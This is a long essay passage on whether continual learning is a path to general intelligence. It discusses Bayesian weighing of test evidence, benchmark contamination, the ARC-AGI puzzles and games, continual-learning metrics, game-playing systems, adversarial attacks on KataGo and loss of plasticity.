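The success of frozen models does not show that general intelligence is possible without lasting learning, since the models in the ten-ability test scored zero for storage. Their success is not evidence for adaptive algorithms either.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith (2026) reject the goal of general intelligence. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, they argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its surroundings, which mathematics can model only partially. They also argue that machine learning is reliable only if future data come from the same distribution as the training data, which they say never happens in human affairs.

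They illustrate the problem with a bet that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, each half the time. Average wealth across a very large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a win followed by a loss leaves a player with 0.9 of the original sum, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. The average over many cases is therefore a poor guide to how a single case develops over time.

If Landgrebe and Smith are right that AGI is unreachable, adaptive learning cannot be a step toward it in any of the five senses. But their argument about changing data shows only that good results on past data do not guarantee good results later. People have no such guarantee either, and they cope partly by adjusting as they go, which seems to be an argument for adaptation. The conclusion that AGI is unreachable depends on the premise that no partial model could be good enough, and the breadth of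 current models makes that premise harder to believe. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the test scores behind such judgments are unreliable.

### How much a result should change your mind

Whether a test score or a demonstration counts as evidence depends on how likely it would have been if the claim were false. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

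probability after = *p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

Here *p* is the probability that the claim is true before the result is known, *a* is the probability of seeing the result if the claim is true, and *b* is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a certain adaptive method would learn a steadily wider range of tasks if engineers kept improving it. Its developers then show a robot adjusting its grip to an unfamiliar cup. A method that could broaden in this way would probably succeed, say 80% of the time. A narrow method would often succeed too, say 60% of the time, because adjusting a grip requires very little breadth.

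In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such methods, the claim is true of 200, and 160 of those succeed with the cup. It is false of the other 800, and 480 of those also succeed. Of the 640 successes, 160 come from methods of which the claim is true, so success with the cup raises the probability that the claim is true from 20% to only 25%.

A harder test might require the robot, after training on cups, to learn to fold laundry with a tenth of the practice that an untrained copy needs. If a method with a broad future passes half the time and a narrow one only 5% of the time, then 100 of the 200 broad methods pass, along with 40 of the 800 narrow ones. The probability that a method that passes has a broad future is then 100/140, or about 71%. Good methods fail this test more often than the cup test, but a pass is much stronger evidence because the ratio of the pass rates, *a* to *b*, is 10 instead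 of 1.33.

This is why most demonstrations of adaptation are weak evidence, while tests of whether learning carries over to new tasks can be much stronger. Repeating a weak demonstration adds less than it seems to. Ten independent results as weak as the cup demonstration would raise the probability from 20% to about 82%, but ten films of the same controller gripping ten different cups are not independent, because a narrow method that can grip one cup can probably grip the others.

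Leaked answers can also make a hard test easy. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from public software projects, on which leading models scored around 80%. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on it, partly because models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Leading models scored roughly 23% on a newer test when it was released. That test used code that was not public, but its tasks were also longer and harder. OpenAI also found that some of the tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct programs, which would have made the models look worse than they were.

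If such a leak increased narrow methods' chance of passing the laundry test from 5% to 40%, a pass would raise the probability from 20% to only about 24%. But leaks cannot explain AI systems' recent proofs of mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades, because no training data contained those proofs.

Selective reporting weakens evidence in a similar way. Landgrebe and Smith cite research on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, which found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best. Suppose a laboratory tries its robot on 20 independent tasks as hard as the laundry and reports one success without mentioning the other attempts. A narrow method has a 64% chance of passing at least one of the 20 by luck, and a method with a broad future is almost certain to do so. The reported success therefore raises the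 probability that the method has a broad future only to about 28%. Success on a single task chosen in advance would have raised it to 71%.

Failures are evidence too. If the robot cannot grip the cup, the probability falls from 20% to about 11%, and if it fails the laundry test, to about 12%. A developer who publishes only successes hides this evidence.

These figures don't apply to the claim that adaptation is necessary for AGI, which depends on what systems can do without it. The result also depends on the reader's starting probability. Someone who finds Landgrebe and Smith largely convincing might start at 1%, and should then move to about 9% after a pass on the laundry test and about 50% after a second, independent pass of the same difficulty. No test result can move a reader who starts at zero because they take "impossible" literally.

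## Testing whether learning carries over to new tasks

Folding laundry was better evidence than gripping a cup because a narrow method would seldom manage it. A real test can lose this advantage if the testers pick the tasks after seeing the results, if the system has practised on near copies of them, or if an engineer has done the difficult part by hand. Someone who knows the right procedure can tell from a published result which of these problems the testers ruled out.

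### How to run the test

A hypothetical company has a software agent that reads invoices. The company says the agent learns by itself and that its experience with invoices helps it with other office documents. All figures for this agent are imaginary.

Before the run, the testers write down the tasks, their order and the score that would count as success. The tasks might be expense claims, delivery notes and insurance forms, with 500 documents of each. Otherwise, the company can report only the kind of document that went well. Tuning can cause a similar problem. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) warn in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that engineers who adjust a system's settings over its whole run of tasks may give it information that a system with only one lifetime could not have. For example, they might run the sequence ten times with different learning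 rates and publish the best run, when a system with one lifetime would get only one attempt.

The testers keep some tasks hidden from the developers. Otherwise the training data may contain the tasks or their answers, and the agent can score well from memory. Hiding the exact tasks isn't always enough, because a developer who knows the format can produce thousands of similar ones to train on. The best hidden tasks are therefore a different kind of task from any that are public.

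The agent should not receive task labels either. Meinert and colleagues distinguish between telling a system which task it faces, which lets it choose the matching behaviour, and telling it when a task ends, which lets it save what it has learned at the right moment. An agent told that a document is an expense claim could switch to a separate set of weights for expense claims. It would never forget anything, but it would be no use in an office where documents arrive unlabelled. Restarting the agent from a clean state between tasks also helps it, because its earlier mistakes no longer have consequences.

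Testers then run a control, a copy of the agent with its learning switched off, on the same documents. Suppose the agent's accuracy on expense claims rises from 60% to 85% over 500 documents, while the control's rises from 60% to 78% because the later claims are simpler. Learning then accounts for only 7 of the 25 points. Testers have to disable the mechanism the agent uses to learn. If it learns by saving notes, freezing its weights won't stop the learning, so the control should be a copy whose notes are erased after every document.

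The frozen copy can show that the agent learned something, but not whether the invoices helped. To find out, the testers need a fresh copy that can learn but has never seen an invoice. If the fresh copy also reaches 85% after 500 expense claims, the agent learned to read expense claims without any transfer from the invoices.

The copies need the same data, storage and computing time. Meinert and colleagues note that a system can look stable without solving the problem if it stops updating, replays all its past data, or keeps a separate model for every task. A system that stops updating can't learn anything new, and the other two methods need more storage or computing with each task. Unequal data may also explain the whole difference between the copies, for example if the company showed its agent 10,000 sample expense claims beforehand and the fresh copy none.

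People can also help the agent during the run, so the testers log every correction, rewritten instruction and restart. They should also log changes to the harness, the software that controls the model's tools and what the model remembers between requests. If an engineer adds a routine that checks the sums on an expense claim, accuracy may jump even though the agent has learned nothing.

Finally, the testers plot performance against experience. Two agents may both finish at 85%, one after 40 documents and the other after 450, and a table of final scores would not show that difference. Frequent testing also catches temporary failures. Meinert and colleagues describe a "stability gap", in which performance on old tasks drops sharply when a new one begins and recovers later. Testing only at the end of each task could miss this drop, even though it could affect customers whose invoices are processed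 during it.

### Measuring forgetting and transfer

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, summarize the results of such a test in three numbers. Each time a system finishes learning a task, they test it on all the tasks, including those it has not been trained on yet. *R*(*i*, *j*) is its accuracy on task *j* just after learning task *i*. There are *T* tasks, and *b*(*j*) is the accuracy of an untrained network on task *j*.

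- average accuracy = [sum of *R*(*T*, *i*), for *i* from 1 to *T*] / *T*
- backward transfer = [sum of *R*(*T*, *i*) − *R*(*i*, *i*), for *i* from 1 to *T* − 1] / (*T* − 1)
- forward transfer = [sum of *R*(*i* − 1, *i*) − *b*(*i*), for *i* from 2 to *T*] / (*T* − 1)

Average accuracy is the system's mean accuracy across all tasks after it has trained on the last one. Backward transfer is how much its performance on earlier tasks changed after it learned later ones, and a large negative value means catastrophic forgetting. Forward transfer is how much better the system does on a task it hasn't yet trained on than an untrained network does.

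Here is an imaginary system that learns three tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After task 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| After task 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| After task 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

- Average accuracy uses the bottom row: (0.50 + 0.80 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.733.
- Backward transfer compares the bottom row with the accuracy on each task when it was new: [(0.50 − 0.90) + (0.80 − 0.90)] / 2 = −0.25.
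- Forward transfer uses the accuracy on each task just before training on it: [(0.20 − 0.10) + (0.30 − 0.10)] / 2 = +0.15.

The system forgets quite a lot and transfers a little. Most of the forgetting is on task 1, where accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.50, so the whole table is worth publishing as well as the averages.

Suppose the engineers had switched off learning after task 1. Every later row would repeat 0.90, 0.20 and 0.10. Backward transfer would be 0, which looks like perfect memory, but average accuracy would be only 0.40. A company could truthfully say that this system "never forgets", so backward transfer means little without average accuracy.

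Forward transfer is also easy to misread, because it measures how well a system does on a new task before practising it, not how fast it learns. A system that begins a new task no better than an untrained network, but then masters it with a tenth of the usual practice, has a forward transfer of 0. The laundry test was meant to detect this faster learning, which only a learning curve would show. The untrained baseline can also be too easy to beat. A large language model does better than an untrained network at almost anything, so a fairer baseline is the same model before it started on the sequence of tasks.

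A model can lose accuracy on a task without losing the underlying knowledge. Hou and colleagues cite research on language models that found some "spurious forgetting", in which a model stops responding in the way a task requires but keeps the knowledge and can recover. Retesting after a short reminder would help distinguish this from a real loss of knowledge.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tried the measures on several kinds of task. In one experiment, a network had to recognise handwritten digits in 20 tasks. Each task rotated the digits by a different angle and had only 1,000 training examples. Their own method, gradient episodic memory, stores a few examples from each task, as replay does, but uses them to restrict updates. If an update would raise the error on the stored examples, the method changes it to the nearest update that would not. The results below are for one pass and five passes through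 each task's data.

| Method | Average accuracy, one pass | Backward transfer, one pass | Average accuracy, five passes | Backward transfer, five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.53 | −0.08 | 0.43 | −0.40 |
| A separate small network for each task | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.55 | −0.19 | 0.61 | −0.11 |
| Gradient episodic memory | 0.86 | +0.05 | 0.89 | −0.02 |

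More training made the ordinary network worse overall, because each task overwrote more of what it had learned from earlier ones. The separate networks forgot nothing, but each had only a twentieth as many hidden units. Gradient episodic memory did about as well as an ordinary network trained on the data in shuffled order, which scored 0.83 after one pass and 0.89 after five. After one pass, gradient episodic memory had slightly positive backward transfer, meaning that training on later angles improved its accuracy on earlier ones.

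This is real transfer, but between very similar tasks, because all 20 involve the same ten digits. The methods also differed in training time, from 11 seconds for the ordinary network to 135 for gradient episodic memory and 169 for elastic weight consolidation. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato searched for the best settings for each method and reported the best results. This treats the methods alike but probably makes them all look better than they would with one attempt.

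In another of their experiments, the network had to recognise 100 kinds of object, five in each task, and had a separate output layer for each task. The task label therefore narrowed the possible answers from 100 to five, which raised the accuracy of random guessing from 1% to 20%.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The main attempt to measure learning on unfamiliar tasks is the ARC-AGI series, which applies Chollet's definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. In versions 1 and 2, released in 2019 and March 2025, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A simple rule might be to keep only the largest shape and give it the colour of the smallest. Every puzzle is unique, so remembering old solutions doesn't help, and there are not enough examples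 for ordinary training.

People find the puzzles fairly easy. On average, people take about 30 seconds per puzzle in version 1 and about 300 seconds in version 2, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the third version. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tested version 2 on more than 400 people to make sure the puzzles were solvable.

Computers did poorly on these puzzles for years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answered immediately did badly no matter how much text they had trained on. Scores rose when systems began to work on each puzzle individually. In 2024, the best competition entry reached 53.5% on version 1 through test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights during use. OpenAI's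 o1 and o3 models made progress by reasoning at length before answering.

AI systems also came to score above 90% on version 2 within about a year and a half. In December 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that the best commercial model scored 37.6%. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, according to the foundation's results page. The winner of the 2026 competition, Yi-Chia Chen of the Fields Model Initiative in Vienna, scored 91.25% with open-source AI and no internet access, as her team announced in *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

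This history is evidence that adapting to the task at hand matters, since systems that only recalled what they had learned kept scoring near the bottom. But the adaptation only had to last for one puzzle, and the scores don't show how much of the later progress came from practice on similar puzzles.

The foundation believes that such practice took place. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on version 2, the prompt gave the grids as numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or its colour code. The model's reasoning nevertheless matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as the puzzles do. Its training data very probably included a lot of ARC-AGI data.

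The *ARC-AGI-3* report explains how a developer could exploit this, deliberately or not. A model writes new puzzles in the same style, solves them, checks the answers automatically and trains on the reasoning that worked. This cycle can repeat for millions of puzzles, until the training data cover the possible rules so densely that a hidden puzzle is hardly new. The model can then pass the private test without adapting much, even though the test is still secret.

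### Games without instructions

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the foundation's aim for every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Version 3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Players get no instructions and have to find out the rules and the goal by trying things. Later levels combine what earlier ones taught. For example, a player might discover on level 1 that a key rotates a block and on level 2 that blocks of the same colour open a gate, then need both facts on level 4.

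The designers tried to make earlier knowledge useless beyond a few basics, such as the idea that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different, the designers looked for a single program that could solve both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions. If they found one, the games were probably too similar. They also rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, apart from easy opening levels.

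The foundation divided the games into 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for its competition. In response to what happened with the puzzles, it made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave most of them different mechanics.

Ten members of the public tried each game without training, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people finished each game, not that a typical person solves them all. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so those who gave up don't count. On a hard level, the baseline could come from two or three people.

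To score a level, the testers divide the human baseline number of actions by the system's number and square the result. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. Testers stop a model once it has used five times the human number, when finishing the level would be worth only 4%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1/15 and level 5 has a weight of 5/15.

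Suppose one system matches the human baseline on the first three of five levels and never finishes the fourth. It scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. Another system finishes all five levels but always needs twice the human number of actions, so it scores 25%. The formula thus favours understanding part of a game quickly over completing all of it slowly. Beating the baseline earns a little extra credit, which can make up for a slow level but not for an unfinished one. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described slightly different rules at launch, with a baseline set by the second-best of ten people and no extra credit, which may be why early articles give slightly different scores.

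Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as its tester will pay for. This makes the comparison with people less equal than it looks. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's best run on the standard setup cost about $26,000 for the 55 semi-private games, or roughly $475 a game. The foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The action count measures how much experience a system needs, which is central to Chollet's definition, but it doesn't include the cost of thinking.

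### From under 1% to 100%

The four leading models the foundation tested at launch scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on the semi-private games. In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported the foundation's analysis of 160 of their games. The models often noticed what a single action did but failed to understand how the whole game worked. They also kept mistaking new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for *Breakout*, the bat-and-ball arcade game, and never recovered.

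Scores then rose very quickly:

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | 0.5% | Not reported |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3%, in OpenAI's own test |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
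| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Probably 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's December results. Fable 5.2 scored higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup, but only GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the other setup.

The two setups differ in what a model can carry from one move to the next. In the standard setup, the software passes the model's reply on to its next turn, but the model loses any reasoning it hasn't written down. The Decoder reported that in July OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with its own software, which kept the reasoning and summarised old parts of a long conversation instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize now reports results from a similar setup, the Provider Adapter harness, separately from standard results.

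Suppose a model works out on its third move that touching a yellow block sends the player back to the start. On the standard setup, it has to write this down to keep it. If it doesn't, it will probably touch another yellow block a few moves later and use up actions relearning this. With the adapter, the reasoning from the third move is still available. Each model's weights are the same in both setups, so the gaps of 37 points for GPT-6 Astra and 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra come mainly from how well the whole system preserves what it has found out.

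Reasoning effort affected scores much less than the setup did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort. With the adapter, scores ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9%, and the lowest came from a run with the effort set to "none". Changing the setup at a fixed level of effort changed the score by 36 to 81 points. On the games that both setups solved, the model used about half as many tokens (the units of text it reads and writes) with the adapter as without it.

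The standard score is better for comparing models, because every model gets the same minimal interface, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter score is better for predicting what a customer would get from the product. Mixing the two is misleading. ARC Prize's results page lists one figure per model without naming the setup, so its OpenAI figures jump from 7.78% in July to 99.95% in September. On the standard setup, OpenAI's score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain. The page's 97.72% for Fable 5.2 is probably an adapter score, since its figure for Gemini 4 Argon matches the adapter score that Faisal reports.

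The adapter's gains are more meaningful than some others because nobody wrote it specially for these games. By contrast, researchers at Duke University built a harness for Opus 4.6 before launch using three public games, and the foundation then tried it on the rest. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. Scores that depend this much on whether the software suits the game are a poor measure of general ability. The foundation made the same point by releasing a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

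### Practice, secrecy and computing limits

By July, developers had known the format for months, so contamination was possible again. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) presented the model's record score of 30.2% as a sign of strong logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raised the possibility that Anthropic had trained the model on similar puzzles and rewarded the skills they need, though nobody has shown that it did.

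The article also reported results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 there than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thought this was consistent with training on that type of game. This is only one private test, but checks like it can separate practice from general ability because they test similar skills in games the developer has not seen.

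Other researchers can't easily repeat the official test because the foundation does not release the hidden games for general academic use. *Schema* (2026) therefore used the 25 public games. The foundation does not count scores on those games as progress toward AGI, because they are easier and any developer can study them. Keeping the other games hidden protects the test, but it also means almost no one outside the foundation can check the most important scores.

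The annual competition limits the amount of computing instead. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), entrants' systems run offline on hidden games, with one graphics processor and a nine-hour limit. Commercial models have no such limit. Faisal reports that the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, which is remarkable with so little hardware. But the entrants built their systems for these games, so the result is evidence of how well specialists can automate this kind of adaptation, and little evidence of whether the same systems could learn anything else.

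### Learning within a game and between games

Practice on similar games may have helped the recent models, but GPT-6 Astra also learned a good deal during play. ARC Prize reports that the model made up a shorthand as it played and used it to note where objects were, what each control did and which moves it still planned to make. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then one for combat and another for moving patrols. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

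This counts as adaptation, and some of the learning carries over from a game's early levels to its later ones. However, the model keeps what it learns in its notes and the conversation, and its weights don't change. The scores are therefore good evidence that a model with frozen weights can learn an unfamiliar, self-contained task in about as many moves as a person, but not that updating weights after deployment brings general intelligence nearer.

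The score doesn't depend on lasting memory. It counts only a system's first attempt at each game, and the testers never go back to see what the system remembers. The results therefore can't be used to calculate backward transfer, which compares performance on a task before and after learning others.

Testers could extend the games to measure whether learning carries over. A system could play twenty games in a row and then new levels of the first one, while a second copy did the same but lost its memory after every game. If the first copy needed fewer actions on the new levels, it would have kept something useful. Testers could also check whether a system finishes its twentieth game in fewer actions than a copy that plays that game first. If it did, it would be getting better at learning games in general.

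The games are also much simpler than most of what people do. ARC Prize says they have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared "the AGI era" based on the 99.9% result. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but said it was not claiming GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

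Success on several separate tests would not settle the matter either, because different systems might pass different ones. Meinert and colleagues list ten properties they want in an agent that learns throughout its life, including stable memory, continued ability to learn, and skills acquired before they are needed. They know of no published evaluation that shows all ten in one agent. They propose a test in a single persistent world, with no task labels and no restarts, where a mistake on the first day can still matter on the last. Most of them work for FractalBrain, a London company, and they call their list opinionated. Still, their test would be much closer than separate tests to what people usually mean by learning from experience.

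Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas, so a good test of lasting memory will probably have to come from someone else.

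## Results from game players and systems trained on task after task

GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games without changing its weights. Systems that do change their weights through their own experience have a longer record, mostly in board games, simulated worlds and simulated robots. People call several of them "general", but the word can refer to different achievements:

- General method: one training procedure works on many tasks, though engineers start with an untrained network for each task.
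- General system: one trained network can do many tasks.
- Growing generality: the longer a system learns, the wider the range of tasks it can do.

A general method or a general system can be impressive without becoming more general, but only growing generality would suggest that more of the same learning leads all the way to AGI.

### One method, a new network for each game

AlphaZero is a general method that DeepMind presented in a 2017 preprint and in *Science* in 2018. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, it started from random play with only the rules, reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours, and beat a world-champion program at each. *Learning to Play* explains that the chess and shogi results were a surprise because all earlier strong programs for those games had combined a standard search with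 rules of thumb that people wrote for each game. AlphaZero needed no such rules of thumb.

AlphaZero needed an enormous amount of practice to learn chess. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts its training at about 44 million games in nine hours, or roughly 1,360 games a second. A person playing ten games a day would take about 12,000 years to play that many.

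AlphaZero's result supports the claim that less work remained on the way to general intelligence, because people no longer had to write expert knowledge into a program for each game. It does not support the stronger claim that more of the same learning leads to general intelligence, because another 44 million games might have improved the chess network but would not have enabled it to play Go.

DeepMind's MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), also learned to play without being given the rules. AlphaZero looks ahead by applying the rules to a copy of the board. MuZero's network instead turns the board or screen into a set of numbers, then predicts how those numbers would change after each possible action, which actions are promising and what reward would follow. MuZero uses these predictions to search for its next move. The numbers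 don't have to resemble a board, as long as the predictions that matter for planning are accurate.

Without being given the rules, MuZero reached superhuman play at chess, shogi and Go and outperformed earlier systems on Atari 2600 video games. This made its method relevant to problems whose rules are unknown. But it needed a game to practise on and a score to learn from, and DeepMind trained a new network for each game.

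### Adjusting to a new task within a few tries

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent comes closer to a general system because one network handles a vast number of tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes how DeepMind trained it in XLand 2.0, a program that generates simulated 3D worlds, games and sometimes other players. Some tasks have rules that the agent must discover, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch.

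The agent gets several trials at a task. The world resets after each trial but the agent keeps its memory, so it can find out which objects combine in the first trial and use the answer in the second. The agent could adjust to unseen XLand tasks within a few trials, about as quickly as people do. This ability depended on a curriculum that guided which tasks the agent met, a learning algorithm with a large memory, and distillation, in which one network learns by copying another.

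The speed at test time came from slow, expensive training. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) notes that such agents need thousands of different training tasks, and that a single training run of the Adaptive Agent takes five weeks, which most university laboratories could not afford.

DeepMind tested the agent with frozen weights, so its adaptation resembled a language model's in-context learning. The agent kept nothing from one task to the next, so completing more tasks would not have made it more general. The experiment is good evidence that varied training can produce fast adaptation, but not that learning after deployment makes a system more general.

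### Robots that keep learning after training

In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning in Robotics*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a goal, then let it keep learning by updating its network's weights after every time step. Like the one-weight filter, it learned from only the latest experience, which it then discarded.

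After 500,000 steps in familiar conditions, the researchers suddenly immobilised a back leg, made the floor slippery or moved the area where goals appeared. The network that kept learning had a success rate up to 90% higher than that of the original network, which was kept frozen as a control. The four best versions also did 60% better on average than methods that learn from larger batches of experience.

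The comparison with batch methods used each method's highest success rate, which favors methods that peak and then get worse. Performance did decline over time when the researchers moved on to robots that handle objects, and in harder settings the robots recovered only partly. The researchers did not study forgetting, so it is unknown whether a robot that had learned to walk on three legs could still walk well on four. All the experiments were in simulation, and the slippery floor had a friction coefficient of −1.8, which no real floor has.

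Even so, this is the best evidence among these studies that learning during use can add something a frozen network lacks. It doesn't show that such learning is necessary, because a robot that had practised with many kinds of damage beforehand might have coped without any updates. Vitchutripop and colleagues reply that the world is too large for anyone to anticipate every case. The result also doesn't show growing generality, because learning preserved the robot's ability to walk to a goal after the change but didn't add a new ability.

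### The hole in the Go programs' play

A system can teach itself to play far better than any person and still miss something that a beginner can learn in minutes. Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They studied KataGo, the strongest public Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They froze a copy of KataGo and trained an opponent solely to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

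The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it lost to human amateurs. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often corrected this only one move before the capture. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the opponent still won 72% of its games.

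People could copy the strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversarial program's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The researcher won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost never let a professional lose to anyone.

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. The original opponent's win rate fell close to zero, but after more training the opponent won 47% of games against the repaired network, using a slightly different ring.

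Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences: the hand-made positions, nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve, and a different type of network. The hand-made positions and the nine rounds largely stopped the attacks that the defender had practised against, but newly trained attackers got through every defence:

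| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Positions the defender searched per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, network of December 2023 | Tempts the program into giving away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| More hand-made positions, network of May 2024 | A larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A long ring, with many stones at risk | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring around a small group of the attacker's stones | 42% | 65,536 |
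| Different type of network | Another ring | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against a defender searching 512 positions won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096. But the networks did not learn the general idea from the many examples in their training, although the various rings look much alike to people, who can easily teach a novice to deal with them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because a program that only plays an equal opponent that judges positions the same way may never face the kind of play that exposes its mistakes.

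More self-play had therefore made KataGo stronger without removing the weakness. This is evidence that more of the same learning is not enough, even within one game. It also supports the case for adaptation, because a person who lost to the ring once would look out for it in the next game, whereas a program with frozen weights can keep losing to it. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program as its opponents change, but did not test any.

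Go programs are still strong at ordinary play. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported, but he had a two-stone head start and had studied the program for months. Before the match, he said that beating AI in an even game was "currently impossible", according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

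### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A network can forget old abilities and also lose its capacity to gain new ones, which is called loss of plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) showed that this loss can be serious.

Their main experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They paired up its 1,000 kinds of object to make tasks such as telling cats from houses. For each task, a network trained on 1,200 pictures and was tested on 200 others before moving on to the next pair. The tasks did not get harder, so falling scores meant the network was getting worse at learning.

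Networks classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, networks with standard training did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse. Adjusting the learning rate changed when the decline began but did not prevent it.

In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. It kept practising on the old kinds, so forgetting could not explain a poor result. At first, its earlier learning helped it do better than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. After 40 kinds it fell behind, and the gap grew until its accuracy was 5% lower at 100 kinds.

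The third experiment used a simulated robot shaped like an ant, which learned to walk through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. When the researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the ant did worse after each change. Even when the friction stayed the same, its walking improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every attempt. So a system that keeps learning can lose a skill it already has in an environment that doesn't change, which is a reason to doubt a developer's promise that a product will "get better with use".

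Inside the networks, many units had become dormant, producing almost no output whatever the input, and others had become near-copies of each other. The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, trains the network in the usual way but also replaces a few of its least useful units as it goes:

1. The program scores each unit by multiplying the size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights, and averages this over time. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. With an output of 0.01, it would contribute only 0.006.
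2. It gives the unit with the lowest score new random incoming weights.
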